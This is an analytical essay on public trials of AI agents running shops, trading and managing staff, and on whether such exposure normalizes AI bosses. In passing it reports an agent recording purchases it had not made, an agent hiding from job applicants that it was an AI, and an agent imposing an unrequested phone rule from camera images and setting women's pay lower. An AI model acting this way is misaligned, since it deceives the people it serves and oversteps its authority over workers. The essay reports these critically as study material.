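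People have given money to trading agents anyway. *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (2026) analyses 3,505 user-funded accounts in which agents traded real cryptocurrency for 21 days in February and March 2026. The agents showed no ability to predict which way prices would move. In cryptocurrency trading, AI control of money was already fairly common by early 2026 despite poor results. That fits the critics' idea that people accept the practice before the evidence supports it, but nothing shows that Alpha Arena caused this, and cryptocurrency traders already tended to take risks before AI agents arrived. Nof1 has a commercial interest in AI trading because its main business is a system that helps amateur traders build agents. Even so, its founder, Jay Azhang, told Bloomberg that giving a language model money and leaving it to trade is "not a thing yet".

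### Haggling over employees' belongings

Project Deal went the most smoothly of the trials. In December 2025, Anthropic recruited 69 of its employees and gave each a $100 budget. Claude interviewed them about what they would sell and what they might like to buy. Agents then advertised the goods and haggled with each other on Slack for a week, and could not consult the people they represented. Afterwards the employees met and handed over what their agents had sold, including a snowboard and a bag of ping-pong balls.

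Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) reports 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total. Participants rated the fairness of individual deals at about 4 on a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 meant fair to both sides, and 46% said they would pay for such a service. One man's agent bought him the same model of snowboard he already owned.

Anthropic also ran three parallel versions of the market in which no goods changed hands. In two of them, it secretly gave some participants Claude Haiku 4.5, a weaker model than Claude Opus 4.5, which represented everyone in the real market. For the same item, Opus got $2.68 more than Haiku when selling and paid $2.45 less when buying. The median price was $12. A broken folding bicycle sold for $65 when Opus was the seller's agent and $38 when Haiku was. Yet participants rated the two models' deals as equally fair. Of the 28 people who had Haiku in one mixed market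 and Opus in the other, 11 preferred Haiku's results.

This means that satisfied users are poor evidence that an agent handles money well. People may accept agents after a pleasant experience without noticing that the agent cost them money. Anthropic designed the comparison and published the result, so it would be unfair to accuse the company of hiding the problem.

### What the headlines left out

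All of these trials had features that kept the stakes low. The operators mostly disclosed them, while headlines rarely had room for them.

| Trial | What kept the stakes low | Operator's own account | Headlines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project Vend | Small shops, staff as customers, a human check on purchases | Mentions all of these | The Decoder has the store making money while debating "eternal transcendence" |
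| Newsroom machine | One cabinet, snacks, a reporter doing the stocking | Presents it as a hostile test | Stern's gives the loss and makes clear that it was an office machine |
| AI Village | About $2,000 in donations, help from the audience | Mentions visitors' help in 2025, but names viewers as the main donors only in 2026 | The operator's own title credits the agents with raising $2,000 |
| Alpha Arena | $10,000 a model, 17 days | Warns of luck and small samples | Announce a winner, or a verdict on all models |
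| Project Deal | 69 volunteers from the company, $100 each | Calls it a pilot with self-selected participants | Stress that bots did everything |

Two news articles gave opposite accounts of the same trading results. Jiemian's *Alibaba's Qwen wins global AI investing contest as U.S. rivals post losses* presented them as a Chinese victory, while Protos' *LLM crypto trading contest finds LLMs can’t trade crypto* presented them as a failure of the whole technology. Both articles report that the contest lasted little more than two weeks, but their headlines do not.

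Some coverage made the agents look worse than they were. In *Anthropic's Advanced New AI Tries to Run Vending Machine*, Wilkins wrote that the "advanced new AI" went bankrupt after ordering the PlayStation and the fish, but according to Stern, the older Sonnet 3.7 bought them. Al-Sibai, covering the first phase for the same website, Futurism, called the results "nothing short of hilarious" and took them as proof of how badly AI manages in the real world.

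PYMNTS's *Anthropic Ran a Marketplace and Bots Closed Every Deal* leans the other way. Its opening mentions that the market was private and for selected employees, but its headline emphasizes the absence of humans. Anthropic's own post includes a plain warning in a footnote that the experiment does not reflect how the company thinks agents should be deployed, while the main text says that a world of such agents "isn't far away".

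### Could a human do better?

The operators' public verdicts grew much more favourable within a year. In June 2025, Anthropic said it would not have hired Claudius, and in December it still considered the agent not quite ready for other workplaces. In June 2026, Petersson told Fortune that the vending machine was doing so well after six months that it became "a bit boring", and that after a year, "I don't actually think humans can do much better". Part of this shift is a change of speaker, from Anthropic to Petersson, who heads a startup whose business is autonomous organisations.

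The published record supports the more modest claim that the shop improved a great deal. Anthropic's charts show the losses shrinking and then mostly disappearing. But in November 2025, more than seven months after the start, a sister machine in a newsroom was giving away its stock, though the original machine had supposedly become boring by then. In December, Anthropic was still describing illegal onion contracts.

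No trial put a human in charge of a similar shop with the same customers, so there is no direct comparison to test "much better". The closest comparison is from a simulation, Vending-Bench, where IntuitionLabs reports that leading models earned thousands of dollars on average, against a human baseline of $844. However, the simulation did not include colleagues presenting forged documents.

Petersson's claim got a small test that same week, when about 25 Fortune journalists asked another Andon Labs agent, Vendo, to buy items for attendees before the conference. One editor forged a letter on hotel stationery, much as Long had forged board minutes, and this time the agent rejected it. But it lost track of several orders, recorded purchases it had not made, and then ordered everything in a rush the night before. The goods arrived barely in time, and a competent office manager would probably have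 done better. According to Lichtenberg, Petersson conceded that the agent gets overwhelmed when people ask it for a hundred things in parallel.

He may still be right about simple vending machines. He said that agents do best in simple operations and that shops and cafés are messier. The later losses at Andon Market fit that view. Slashdot relays that Luna's $100,000 had shrunk to $60,000 by September. The models have also improved since Anthropic's last detailed report on the vending business. Andon Labs could settle whether he is right by publishing the machine's accounts, with a log of every human intervention, next to those of a machine that a person runs.

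### Ordinary, comic or unreliable?

Most of these accounts portray agents that handle money as comic and unreliable. A reader who knew the trials only from the press would remember tungsten cubes, a free PlayStation and a chatbot that lost more than half its money on cryptocurrency, and would have little reason to trust an agent with a bank account. Project Deal is the main exception, but few people outside Anthropic took part in anything like it.

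The agents seemed more ordinary to the people who worked around them than they did in the coverage. Anthropic remarked that having an AI-run business in the office had become "surprisingly normal", and thought this worth further research. After three weeks of chaos, Stern wrote that what seemed closer was "having, and accepting, AI colleagues", because the newsroom had come to treat Claudius as a co-worker to tease and outwit. These are impressions from two offices, and neither company measured attitudes before and after. But they are the closest evidence in the record of the effect that critics describe, and in the newsroom that effect appeared even though the agent had failed.

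Step 1 therefore partly holds for money. The trials were often charming, and their operators presented the future that the trials pointed to as close. Anthropic also discussed the risks of job losses and of criminals using money-making agents, so its reports were not simply advertisements. Journalists were harsher about the agents' competence, but they mostly asked whether agents could run a business yet and seldom asked whether they should.

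## What the trials showed about agents hiring, supervising and dismissing people

Two of the trials, Andon Market in San Francisco and Andon Café in Stockholm, gave an agent authority over staff. Mistakes in that role can lead to someone losing their job, as well as to the operator losing money, as happens when an agent runs a vending machine badly. Whether the two trials made an AI boss look ordinary, charming or inevitable depends partly on how much managing the agents did.

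### Hiring in San Francisco

Petersson told NBC News that the agent, Luna, had "full financial autonomy" up to about $100,000. More than 100 people applied for jobs at the shop, and Luna interviewed about 20 and hired two. Fortune (2026) describes both as full-time workers. Pirate Wires (2026), an online publication that visited the shop in August, reports three hires by then and spoke to one who worked part-time. The shop's founders did not expect it to be lucrative, according to SFist (2026).

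Luna did not tell applicants that it was an AI unless they asked. An agent told to make a profit has an incentive to leave out anything that might put off good candidates. Human recruiters have the same incentive, but applicants do not normally think to ask whether a recruiter is human. Applicants who did not ask could not consider whether they wanted an AI manager.

This silence counts against the trial on consent, which matters for step 5 of the charge. It gives little support to step 1, because people cannot get used to AI employers if they do not know they are talking to an AI.

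### Supervising by camera and email

Luna could view still images from a security camera in the shop. According to Claw Times, which cited NBC's reporting, Luna noticed an employee using a phone during a slow hour and added stricter phone rules to the employee handbook. "We saw that, and thought, wow, it feels dystopian," Petersson said.

Without being told to, Luna made a rule for all employees based on a picture of one employee using a phone while the shop was quiet. A human manager might have ignored the phone or spoken to the employee. Luna's rule is the clearest case in either business of an agent using its authority in a way that workers might fear.

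Luna was much worse at organising people's time. It booked an early-morning internet installation without checking that Leah Stamm, its main human contact at Andon Labs, could be there, and then asked her to come to the shop at 8 a.m. the next day. It also failed to schedule staff for the opening, according to SFist, or for the day after, according to Claw Times, and had to email employees to ask if someone could come in. According to TechFeed, a Japanese site summarising a report by The Decoder, Luna once approved a seven-day working week, which may have broken California labour law.

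Both agents nearly always gave workers what they wanted. TechFeed reports that, by Andon Labs' count, Luna and Mona, the agent at the Stockholm café, approved all 26 leave requests they received and issued no warnings for 27 unexcused late arrivals. According to LobsterBlog's *The Leniency Was the Leash* (2026), they usually told latecomers "no worries".

The strict phone rule and the lax attendance record may have the same cause. Current agents respond to whatever input they have just received, such as a photograph of someone on a phone. Enforcing an attendance policy means remembering it for weeks and adding up small events, which Luna did badly. It later lost track of the handbook altogether, so it probably stopped enforcing the phone rule as well.

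The employee who spoke to Pirate Wires called the work "the easiest job I've ever had" and described Luna as "a damn near non-entity". But Felix Carson, who works at the shop, told Time that the situation sickened him and that he was there because he needed a job. He added that being able to do something does not mean that you should, according to InternetUA's *ШІ вперше звільнив людину* (2026), which relays his remarks in Ukrainian. Critics worry that people will grow comfortable with AI managers, but Carson had not done so after months of daily experience with one.

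### The dismissal, step by step

In August 2026 Andon Labs announced that Luna had decided to dismiss an employee, the first time, as far as the company knew, that an AI boss had fired a human. The Star's *A real-life Terminator* (2026) and TechFeed give the fullest accounts of what happened:

1. Luna wrote the handbook six days before the hiring. Three unexcused late arrivals within 30 days would bring a formal written warning, and repeated lateness could lead to dismissal.
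2. The employee came late to 17 of 23 shifts, and once opened the shop 68 minutes late when working alone. Luna formally recorded six of these occasions and let the other 11 pass. The employee also bought snacks on the company card, ignored instructions and left the shop floor without permission.
3. Andon Labs told Luna to do "a deep memory search" for the handbook, and then to consider whether the employee was "really the right fit". Luna found its own rule and proposed a warning.
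4. A researcher pointed out that formal conversations, including a written warning, had already taken place. Luna went through the whole history and recommended dismissal. It offered an alternative, a final written warning with a two-week improvement plan.
5. Staff at Andon Labs reviewed the recommendation and accepted it. Luna had advised that the news should come in a conversation, so a human told the employee.

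People therefore started the process, supplied the fact that changed the recommendation, and made the final decision. The question about the "right fit" was also a strong hint. Employees usually understand what a business owner has in mind when the owner asks whether a colleague belongs there, and language models readily pick up on such cues. Andon Labs openly acknowledged that "we had to remind her to act" and called the case a single event.

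Luna did assemble the evidence, give reasons beyond lateness and set out a milder option, roughly as a personnel department does for a manager. This is best described as a company asking an AI for advice twice and then firing a worker on that advice.

Accounts of the warnings differ. Ynet's *AI agent put in charge of human workers* and Stan's (2026) *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* both describe months of escalating warnings and extra training. This seems to conflict with Andon Labs' count of 27 late arrivals and no warnings across both businesses, unless that count was made earlier. The difference matters for judging whether the employee had a fair chance to improve. If the warnings were given, Luna had forgotten them along with the handbook, so it could not judge whether they had worked.

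The case was also easy. Petersson said that a human manager "would have fired this person much earlier", and few people would defend an attendance record like that. We can learn little from it about how an agent would handle the cases where employees most need a manager with good judgement, such as when a worker is late because of illness or a sick child, or disputes the record.

### The same case before seven models

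Andon Labs replayed the scenario three times with each of seven AI models. According to TechFeed, four recommended dismissal in all three runs, and the more capable models did so more consistently. GPT-5.6 Terra was an exception and never recommended it, and Andon Labs has not said why. The company also tested GPT-4o, an older model with a reputation for flattering its users, after an X user predicted that it would not fire anyone. GPT-4o chose dismissal in 20% of runs.

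The results support a rough trend across models, but three runs are too few to rank them. A model that recommends dismissal 80% of the time will do so in all three runs only about half the time. A model that recommends it 20% of the time has the same chance of never doing so in three runs, so GPT-5.6 Terra may be no less likely to recommend dismissal than GPT-4o.

They also leave out the part of the job Luna failed at, which was noticing the problem during an ordinary week while arranging deliveries and taking customers' calls. That is much harder than recommending dismissal once someone has described the problem.

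Hiring produced more worrying results. When Luna looked for a replacement, it recommended an applicant whose record gave several reasons for concern, and so did the models in all 21 replays. They treated frequent job changes as a sign of broad experience. After Andon Labs reminded them what the dismissed employee had done, they decided in 18 of the 21 replays that someone should check references first. Luna could not reach any of the referees, but it gave the applicant a paid trial shift and again recommended hiring them, as did the models in 17 of 21 replays. The applicant did not get the job because Andon Labs required at least one successful reference check.

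In this case, human review changed the outcome. When an agent approves nearly everyone, it hurts the colleagues who have to cover for a bad hire and the better applicants who lose the place, even though the practice might seem kind.

LobsterBlog argues that this behaviour comes from training, and calls the dismissal a milestone in how "training artifacts substitute for judgment". Anthropic gave a similar explanation for the discounts in Project Vend. If this explanation is right, the leniency may not last. Stan reports that Petersson rejected the idea that the experiment showed AI to be more ruthless than a human boss. Petersson's warning about models trained to pursue goals ruthlessly concerns later models. The replays fit that warning loosely, since the stronger models were more willing to dismiss. But recommending dismissal for someone who misses the start of three shifts in four is hardly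 ruthless, so the replays cannot show where firmness would become harshness.

Luna has also run on more than one model. SFist reported in April that it ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6. The Star gives Claude Opus 4.8 for the time of the dismissal (Stan still gives Sonnet 4.6), and by December it was Claude Fable 5.2. The staff's boss has kept the same name and telephone, but the software that judges their work has changed. People who grow comfortable with a forgiving AI manager could have a different one after an update, so the critics have good reason to distrust acceptance based on pleasant experience, even when the experience was real.

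### The café in Stockholm

Fortune reports that when the café needed a barista, the agent autonomously posted the job, screened CVs, interviewed people by phone and made offers. A photo caption in Nextgov's *Meet Mona, the AI Who Runs a Stockholm Coffee Shop* (2026) describes an AI chatbot in charge "with a human barista following orders".

The baristas often could not follow Mona's orders. When they told Mona that they had no stove to cook its 120 eggs, it suggested the high-speed oven, and they had to explain that the eggs would probably explode. Willison also quotes Andon Labs' account of how Mona, because fresh tomatoes were spoiling, bought 22.5 kg of canned ones for sandwiches that needed fresh ones. The baristas put their "Hall of Shame" where customers could see it. Mona also sent them messages at all hours, which a manager who sleeps at night would be less likely to do.

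Mona had formal authority, but the staff knew what happens in a kitchen, and much of the café's daily management consisted of their corrections. They also showed Mona's mistakes to customers, which is unusual for employees to do to a manager. They evidently did not fear punishment, and they had little reason to, since Mona had never warned anyone for being late.

This makes the café a less useful preview of working for an AI. Staff could not safely laugh at an AI manager in a warehouse or call centre, where software already sets the pace of work and the employer wants the savings.

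### Trading results

Neither business has made a profit. Thirteen days after opening, Andon Market reported growing revenue, consignment deals, relationships with local artists and a new book club in a post written in Luna's voice, but conceded that novelty brings people in only once. By mid-August the balance was $61,186, according to LobsterBlog, down from $100,000 in March. According to Slashdot's headline about the visit, SFGATE's reporter found no customers and nothing useful to buy in September.

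The fall of about $39,000 is hard to interpret without accounts. Five months' rent at $7,500 a month comes to $37,500. If the rent came out of Luna's budget, the rest of the business roughly broke even, which would be respectable for a new gift shop. If Andon Labs paid the rent and wages separately, Luna lost the same amount while paying almost none of a shop's normal costs.

The shop was still open in December. A photograph with KQED's podcast episode of 2 December, *When Your Boss Is AI (And Can Fire You)*, shows $26,247.21 on the shop's customer screen, with no label. The figure could be the money left or the sales to date.

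The café spent its money faster. Daily Sabah's *Meet Mona*, an Associated Press report published some time after the café opened in mid-April, reports sales of more than $5,700 and less than $5,000 left of the original $21,000 budget. Some of the money presumably went on setting up.

The employee who spoke to Pirate Wires worried more about these losses than about the dismissal of a colleague, whom he had found unreliable and strange to work with. In an ordinary shop his worry would be justified, because owners who lose money for months cut hours or jobs.

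### Who the employer is

Andon Labs, not Luna, is the legal employer of the staff at Andon Market. It guarantees their pay and gives them the full protection of employment law. As Stan's article points out, the safety comes from this employment structure.

The safeguard considerably reduces the risk to staff. Guaranteed pay presumably means that wages do not depend on the shop's takings, so Andon Labs, not the staff, loses money when Luna makes bad purchases. Workers can also complain to a human employer that has a reputation to protect. If an agent forgot a payday or approved an illegal schedule, that would be a problem for the company, which could fix it.

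But the guarantee does not make the job safe, and the dismissed employee faced the ordinary consequences of being fired. Fortune reports that the company added "For now" to its promise that nobody's livelihood depends on an AI's judgement "alone". The company kept that promise in this case, because people reviewed the decision.

The safeguard hides much of what an AI employer would be like. A commercial operator would adopt an AI manager mainly to save money, and would not pay researchers to read its messages. It might not keep paying staff through months of losses, and its agent would be under pressure to cut hours, which Luna was not. The easy job the employee described was possible partly because a research company covered the losses, so it is a poor guide to what other workers can expect.

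Andon Labs could not ethically have made the experiment more realistic by paying people less reliably or leaving them with no human to appeal to. Either change would have caused harms that the trial is supposed to help prevent. The better course is to keep the protections and report every decision about staff that the company prompted, changed or blocked. Andon Labs has given such an account of the dismissal and the failed reference check. Without the full list, outsiders cannot tell whether those two cases were exceptions or whether people influenced most of Luna's decisions about staff.

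The safeguard also fits poorly with the company's own pitch. Andon Labs says on its Y Combinator profile that "Safety from humans in the loop is a mirage", meaning that people who approve an AI's actions do not make it safe. At Andon Market, people in the loop kept out an applicant with no working references and had to prompt the one disciplinary decision that the company publicised. Andon Labs may be right that human approval will fail when agents make thousands of decisions a day, but a shop with a few employees has not reached that point.

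### "AI fires worker"

Much of the coverage overstated Luna's independence. The headline of Perrigo's (2026) Time article, *Claude Was Put in Charge of Human Workers—and Fired One*, mentions no human decision in the dismissal. InternetUA's headline called Claude a tough boss, although the article describes a manager that was too soft. *首个被AI老板开除的人类员工是谁* (艺态研判, 2026), a post on the Chinese portal Sina, described the dismissal as a language model's independent decision. Earlier, Good Morning America's *This San Francisco shop is run completely by an AI agent* had described the founders as "free to sit back and observe".

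The error also appears in *AI Manager Fires Human Employee in San Francisco Store* (2026), an entry in the OECD's database of AI incidents. Its AI-generated summary states that the AI manager fired the employee and does not mention the prompts or the human review. The entry cites financial harm to the store as the reason for its classification, which is odd because a person had lost a job.

Lack of space does not excuse this, since Scottish Legal News' *And finally… misanthropic* fitted the forgotten handbook, the first proposal of a warning and the further prompting into a few sentences of a humorous column. The Decoder's headline added that the firing came "only after humans reminded it of its own rules". Andon Labs had published these details, so it did not mislead journalists about them, but it chose to present the event as a historic first, and most headlines repeated that claim. The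 claim itself needs qualifying. InternetUA notes that algorithms had already dismissed workers in jobs such as delivery, and that the novelty was the involvement of a large language model.

Overstating an agent's autonomy lends the critics some support, because readers who believe that an AI already fires people on its own may conclude that the change has happened and that objecting is pointless. Accepting it for that reason would be unwarranted, since the trial did not test an agent that dismisses people without help. The overstatement also hides who was responsible, because a reader who thinks Luna fired the employee is less likely to ask why people at Andon Labs approved it.

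The exaggeration also weakens the critics' case. A story about a Terminator does not make AI authority look ordinary or charming, and calling something the first of its kind marks it as rare. KQED reports that the firing led some advocates to warn about "robo-bosses", so the exaggeration seems to have stirred up some opposition. Critics also cannot consistently complain that Andon Labs left a worker at the mercy of a machine and argue that the machine's independence was mostly for show. They can say that the publicity accustoms people to something the trial did not contain, but that objection would not apply to a trial that was reported accurately.

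The tone of coverage varied with the power Luna was using. Coverage of hiring and daily management was mostly light, with explosive eggs in Stockholm and a café that Nextgov said "looks like any other coffee shop", and it fits step 1 fairly well. Coverage of dismissal was alarmed and fits step 1 poorly, except for the suggestion of inevitability. The alarming headlines came from an arrangement in which software compiles a case against an employee and a person approves it. An ordinary company could copy that far more easily than a shop with no human manager, and it is less likely to make the news because a person still signs the dismissal letter.

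## Whether exposure makes the public more willing to accept and buy AI agents

An employer who wanted to copy Andon Labs' arrangement, in which software builds the case and a person signs the letter, would need staff and customers who would tolerate it. Step 2 of the charge is that publicity about the trials makes people more tolerant, and step 4 is that this tolerance extends to commercial agents. Critics seldom explain how reading about a gift shop would change anyone's mind. Psychologists have studied two effects that might explain such a change, and driverless cars are a precedent for how people react when AI takes over a familiar job in public.

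### Liking what is familiar

People tend to like something more after coming across it several times, even if they have learned nothing about it. The psychologist Robert Zajonc named this the mere exposure effect in 1968. Bornstein's 1989 meta-analysis found an average correlation of 0.26 between exposure and liking, which means exposure accounts for about 7% of the variation in liking.

Zajonc, Markus and Wilson (1974), in *Exposure Effects and Associative Learning*, tested whether the effect survives a bad first impression. They showed 96 students photographs of Chinese men, for two seconds at a time and up to 25 times each. Half the students believed the men were distinguished scholars and scientists, and half believed they were criminals. Some students also heard the man's supposed field or crime every time his picture appeared. Ratings of the "criminals" started lower but also rose with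 repetition, unless the students heard a crime at every showing. Those students' overall ratings stayed roughly flat, although they came to see the men as more handsome, less good and less honest.

Someone who keeps seeing the name Andon Market without any details is like the students who saw only faces, and should come to like the shop a little more. Most coverage of the trials, however, reported a failure by the agent, such as the free PlayStation or the 120 eggs. Readers of those stories are more like the students who kept hearing about crimes, so they might grow fonder of Luna without trusting it any more with money.

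Few people have seen enough of these stories for repeated exposure to have a strong effect. *Headlines win elections*, an experiment on how invented news headlines affect voting, notes that about ten presentations tend to produce a reliable effect, and that for some kinds of material the effect reverses, especially after 30 or more. The experiment itself used 40 presentations. A typical newspaper reader has probably come across Andon Market two or three times.

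Competing news may weaken the effect further. Mrkva and Van Boven (2020), in *Salience Theory of Mere Exposure*, argue that repetition increases liking mainly by making one thing stand out from the others around it. They compared earlier experiments in which people saw a Chinese character nine times. People rated it 0.77 on a scale from −3 to 3 when the other characters in the slideshow appeared only three times, but −0.02 when the others appeared 243 times. Those figures come from separate experiments, so Mrkva and Van Boven then varied relative and absolute frequency independently. Being shown more often than the alternatives again raised liking, while the absolute number of showings had no significant effect. Stories about AI-run shops compete with a lot of other news about AI, so they are more like the character whose alternatives appeared 243 times.

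The analogy is also weak because these experiments measure how much people like a face or a symbol, and liking something doesn't require deciding what it should be allowed to do. A reader can find Luna endearing and still think software should not hire people. Mere exposure could help explain why someone chooses one company's agent over another's, but it is a poor explanation for why someone would change their mind about letting software hire people.

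### Wrongs that lose their sting

The second effect is more relevant to the charge because it concerns moral judgement. *The Moral Repetition Effect* (Effron, 2022) reports seven experiments in which 3,301 people judged a misdeed as less unethical and less deserving of punishment if they had already read the same description of it. Repetition weakened their emotional reaction, which made their judgements milder. When Effron told participants to judge by reason instead of emotion, the effect disappeared. *Replicability and generalizability of the repeated exposure effect on moral condemnation* (Orchinik, Bhui and Rand, 2025) reports a similar result for fake news with a larger set of headlines.

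In laboratory studies, participants saw the repeated descriptions only minutes apart, which is not how people follow the news. For *Repeatedly Encountered Descriptions of Wrongdoing Seem More True but Less Unethical*, Pillai, Fazio and Effron therefore sent five headlines a day for 15 days to the phones of 607 Americans as they went about their lives. Some headlines described invented corporate misconduct, such as a cosmetics company harming animals. On the sixteenth day, participants rated eight headlines they had seen before and eight new ones on a scale from 0 (not at all unethical) to 100.

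The new misdeeds scored 80.85 on average and the repeated ones 79.40. After adjusting for differences between people and headlines, Pillai and colleagues estimated that repetition lowered scores by 1.43 points, about half the effect found in earlier laboratory studies. Each further reading had a smaller effect than the one before. Under their model, scores drop by about 2.2 points after 16 readings, with a quarter of that drop coming from the second reading.

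Reduced anger explained most of the change. Repetition also made the misdeeds seem less unusual, but this explained only about a quarter as much of the change as reduced anger did. Critics of the trials have this second effect in mind when they worry that people will come to see common behavior as right.

If the effect applies to the trials, someone disturbed by Luna's phone rule, or by the news that an AI had "fired" a worker, should be very slightly less disturbed after reading it again, but the effect gives no reason to expect them to approve. The misdeeds in the texting study still scored 79 out of 100 after repetition. Pillai and colleagues reasonably argue that small shifts can matter across millions of readers, but a shift of one or two points would move few people from opposing AI bosses to supporting them.

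The effect also depends on people first seeing something as wrong and feeling angry about it. Many readers found the vending machine and the café funny, so the effect is more relevant to coverage of surveillance and dismissal than to coverage of tungsten cubes. Participants also read identical text each time, whereas news reports differ. Pillai and colleagues expect the effect to hold when the text varies, but they did not test this.

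Hostile coverage may cancel the normalizing effect of exposure. *Affective and cognitive underpinnings of moral condemnation* (Brady and Effron, 2025) reports five experiments in which 3,939 people repeatedly encountered corporate misdeeds from several sources. Repetition dulled participants' emotions, which softened their judgements, but it also suggested that the misdeed was notorious, which made their judgements harsher. The softening effect was usually stronger. When the experimenters drew attention to more than a million negative reactions to each repeated misdeed, the two effects balanced and repetition no longer softened judgements. A story shown with many angry comments should therefore do less to normalize AI bosses than the same story told neutrally.

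Participants in the texting study also rated the false headlines as more likely to be true when they had seen them before (51 against 47 out of 100). Many headlines about the dismissal at Andon Market left out the people who prompted and approved it. If repetition has the same effect here, readers who see this version several times will become a little more convinced that AI already dismisses staff by itself.

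### What happened with driverless cars

Driverless cars are the closest precedent because companies tested them in public, among people who had not agreed to take part, before most people had any experience of them. Surveys consistently find that people who have ridden in a driverless car are much more comfortable with them than people who have not.

In a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 US adults, 5% said they had ridden in a driverless car (Bishop, 2026, *5% of Americans say they've ridden in a driverless car*). A survey of 8,567 at about the same time put the share at 7% (Batur and Pendyala, *America meets the self-driving car*). The market research company JD Power (2024) also treated people who had not ridden but lived in a city with robotaxis (driverless taxis) as a separate group.

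| Survey | What it measured | Riders | Non-riders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bishop, February 2026 | Extremely or very comfortable riding | 40% | 5% |
| Batur and Pendyala, February and March 2026 | Somewhat or very comfortable riding alone | 72% | 21% |
| JD Power, 2024 | Confidence in riding | 76% | 20% in general, 34% in robotaxi cities |

These gaps do not show that riding changed anyone's mind, because people choose whether to ride. In Batur and Pendyala's survey, almost 13% of adults aged 25 to 44 had ridden, against 1% of those over 65, and people with graduate degrees were nearly six times as likely to have ridden as people with some college education or an associate degree. Comfort was also higher among the young, the educated, men and people with high incomes, so many riders were probably more comfortable than average before their first trip. The ride may have reassured them further,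 but a survey taken at one moment cannot separate that effect from the comfort they already had.

Even if riding explained the whole gap in comfort between riders and everyone else, it would have changed national opinion little so far. If Batur and Pendyala's riders had been no more comfortable than everyone else, 21% of all adults would have been comfortable riding alone, instead of nearly 25%. Only 7% of adults have tried the technology, which limits the effect to about four points, and a far smaller share has ever bought anything from Luna.

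The 34% in robotaxi cities is more relevant to the charge, since most people encounter the trials as onlookers. These residents had not chosen to ride but saw the cars around them, and they were 14 points more confident than non-riders in general. Part of the gap may come from seeing the cars behave well on ordinary streets, which would not count as normalization because it is evidence of how well they drive. Companies' choice of where to start may also explain part of it, since people in cities such as San Francisco and Phoenix were probably more receptive to begin with.

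Surveys repeated over several years give the critics less support. JD Power's *Confidence in Self-Driving Vehicles Remains Stalled* (2026) reports a public confidence index of 37 out of 100 in 2023 and 39 in both 2024 and 2026. Between 2024 and 2026, the share of people who could correctly identify full automation rose from 43% to 58%. Bryan Reimer, a researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, which collaborates on the index, said that larger pilots and more public education would not be enough without transparent performance data and clear accountability.

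Polls by the motoring organisation AAA also show no steady growth in trust. According to Kelley Blue Book's *Survey*, 15% of Americans told AAA in 2022 that they would trust a self-driving car, 9% did in 2024, and 13% in 2025. The latest poll had 888 respondents and a margin of error of 4.4 points, so these changes may mean little. *Trends in U.S. Drivers' Perceptions and Attitudes Toward Vehicle Automation, 2019–2025* (Zhang, Steinbach and colleagues, 2026) found that comfort with fully automated trains and subways rose over those years, while comfort with robotaxis and privately owned automated cars fell. Robotaxis were spreading and attracting publicity in the same period, so publicity for a technology can coincide with falling acceptance of it.

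The car surveys also suggest that acceptance of one use spreads only a little to others. In JD Power's 2026 survey, 54% of people had high trust in a driverless car to pick up food, but only 31% trusted one to transport children. People were most comfortable with the idea of driverless trucks carrying goods, yet only 16% were comfortable sharing the road with one. This is a problem for step 4, which depends on acceptance spreading from a small experimental shop to products that handle people's own savings and jobs.

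Three quarters of Batur and Pendyala's respondents wanted to be able to take over the car manually if something went wrong, and three quarters wanted communities to have a say in how AI is used in transport. Riders were as likely as non-riders to want each of these. If people respond to AI agents in the same way, they may trust an agent more after a good experience but still want a person to be able to overrule it.

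### Opinion on AI bosses and AI helpers

Opinion on AI managers seems to have moved much faster than opinion on cars, which is the kind of rapid change critics warn about. *What an AI Boss Gets Right* (2026), an article in the business magazine SUCCESS, cites a 2025 Businessolver survey in which 42% of workers said they would be comfortable reporting to an AI manager, up from 26% a year earlier.

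The trials are unlikely to have caused most of the 16-point rise in a single year. The two that put an agent in charge of staff did not open until the following April, and Project Vend's agent managed only snacks. People's growing use of chatbots at work is a likelier explanation. The poll does show that acceptance can rise before there is much evidence about how AI managers perform. Whether that acceptance is unwarranted depends on people's reasons. SUCCESS suggests that workers expect an AI boss to be consistent, with no favouritism or mood swings. That would be a reason to accept one, though perhaps a mistaken one, as the magazine also reports that Luna set women's pay $2 an hour below that of the man it hired.

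It is also easier to express comfort with an AI manager than to work for one. Respondents may have pictured a fair and efficient scheduling program. The employee at Andon Market who told Time that the situation sickened him was judging a real agent.

People are also more willing to let others have AI agents than to use them themselves. In *Public Perceptions and Acceptance of Socially Intelligent AI Agents* (2026), Mathur, Liang and colleagues asked 200 US adults about chatbots and robots in homes and hospitals, such as one that raises the alarm when an elderly parent falls. Participants rated whether they would seek out each service, whether they would avoid it, and whether they would be glad it existed for others who wanted it. In all 12 scenarios, they were more in favor of others having the service than of using it themselves. The average gap was 0.20 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about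 0.8 points on the original five-point scale.

None of the scenarios involved a shop, a bank account or a boss, and Mathur and colleagues told participants to assume that the agent performed at least as well as an average person, which removes the main doubt that the trials raised. Some of the gap may also reflect a lack of need, since a person without elderly parents has no use for a fall alarm but no objection to one. The distinction is still useful for testing the charge. If the public is happy for other people to have AI managers, governments will feel little pressure to forbid them, even though few workers want one. But companies that sell personal agents need customers who want the product for themselves.

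Mathur and colleagues also found that people who rated their own understanding of AI highly were more willing to seek out the services. Willingness averaged 0.72 in the quarter of participants who rated themselves highest and 0.45 in the lowest quarter. The link held after the researchers accounted for how often people used chatbots and robots. However, self-ratings are a weak guide to what people know, and AI enthusiasts may rate themselves highly.

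Nearly half the participants in Project Deal said they would pay for an agent to haggle for them. The participants were all volunteers from Anthropic, so this is a poor guide to public demand for AI that spends money.

### How people reacted to the trials

*What happens when AI runs a store*, a report in the newsletter Sources from Andon Market's first month, says that customers must telephone Luna to complete a purchase. This isn't technically necessary, but Andon Labs wants people to experience checking out with an AI. Petersson told the newsletter that most people think of AI as just chatbots, and that he wanted to point to something in the real world that was clearly more. The exposure is deliberate, but its stated purpose is to make people take AI more seriously while they can still influence what happens.

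An employee told Sources that the most consistent thing customers do at the till is haggle with Luna and ask for discounts, much as Anthropic's staff did with Claudius. They seem to treat the agent as a game, which doesn't mean they endorse it, but a customer who has joked with an AI shopkeeper may well find the next one less strange. The same employee said that her job interview by phone went smoothly until Luna revealed near the end that it was an AI, which she found jarring.

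People who stayed away were often harsher. Soon after the opening, one online commenter noted that the shop had already attracted hostile Google reviews, and added that people might eventually forget. The disagreement about step 2 is over whether that hostility lasts once the shop is no longer news.

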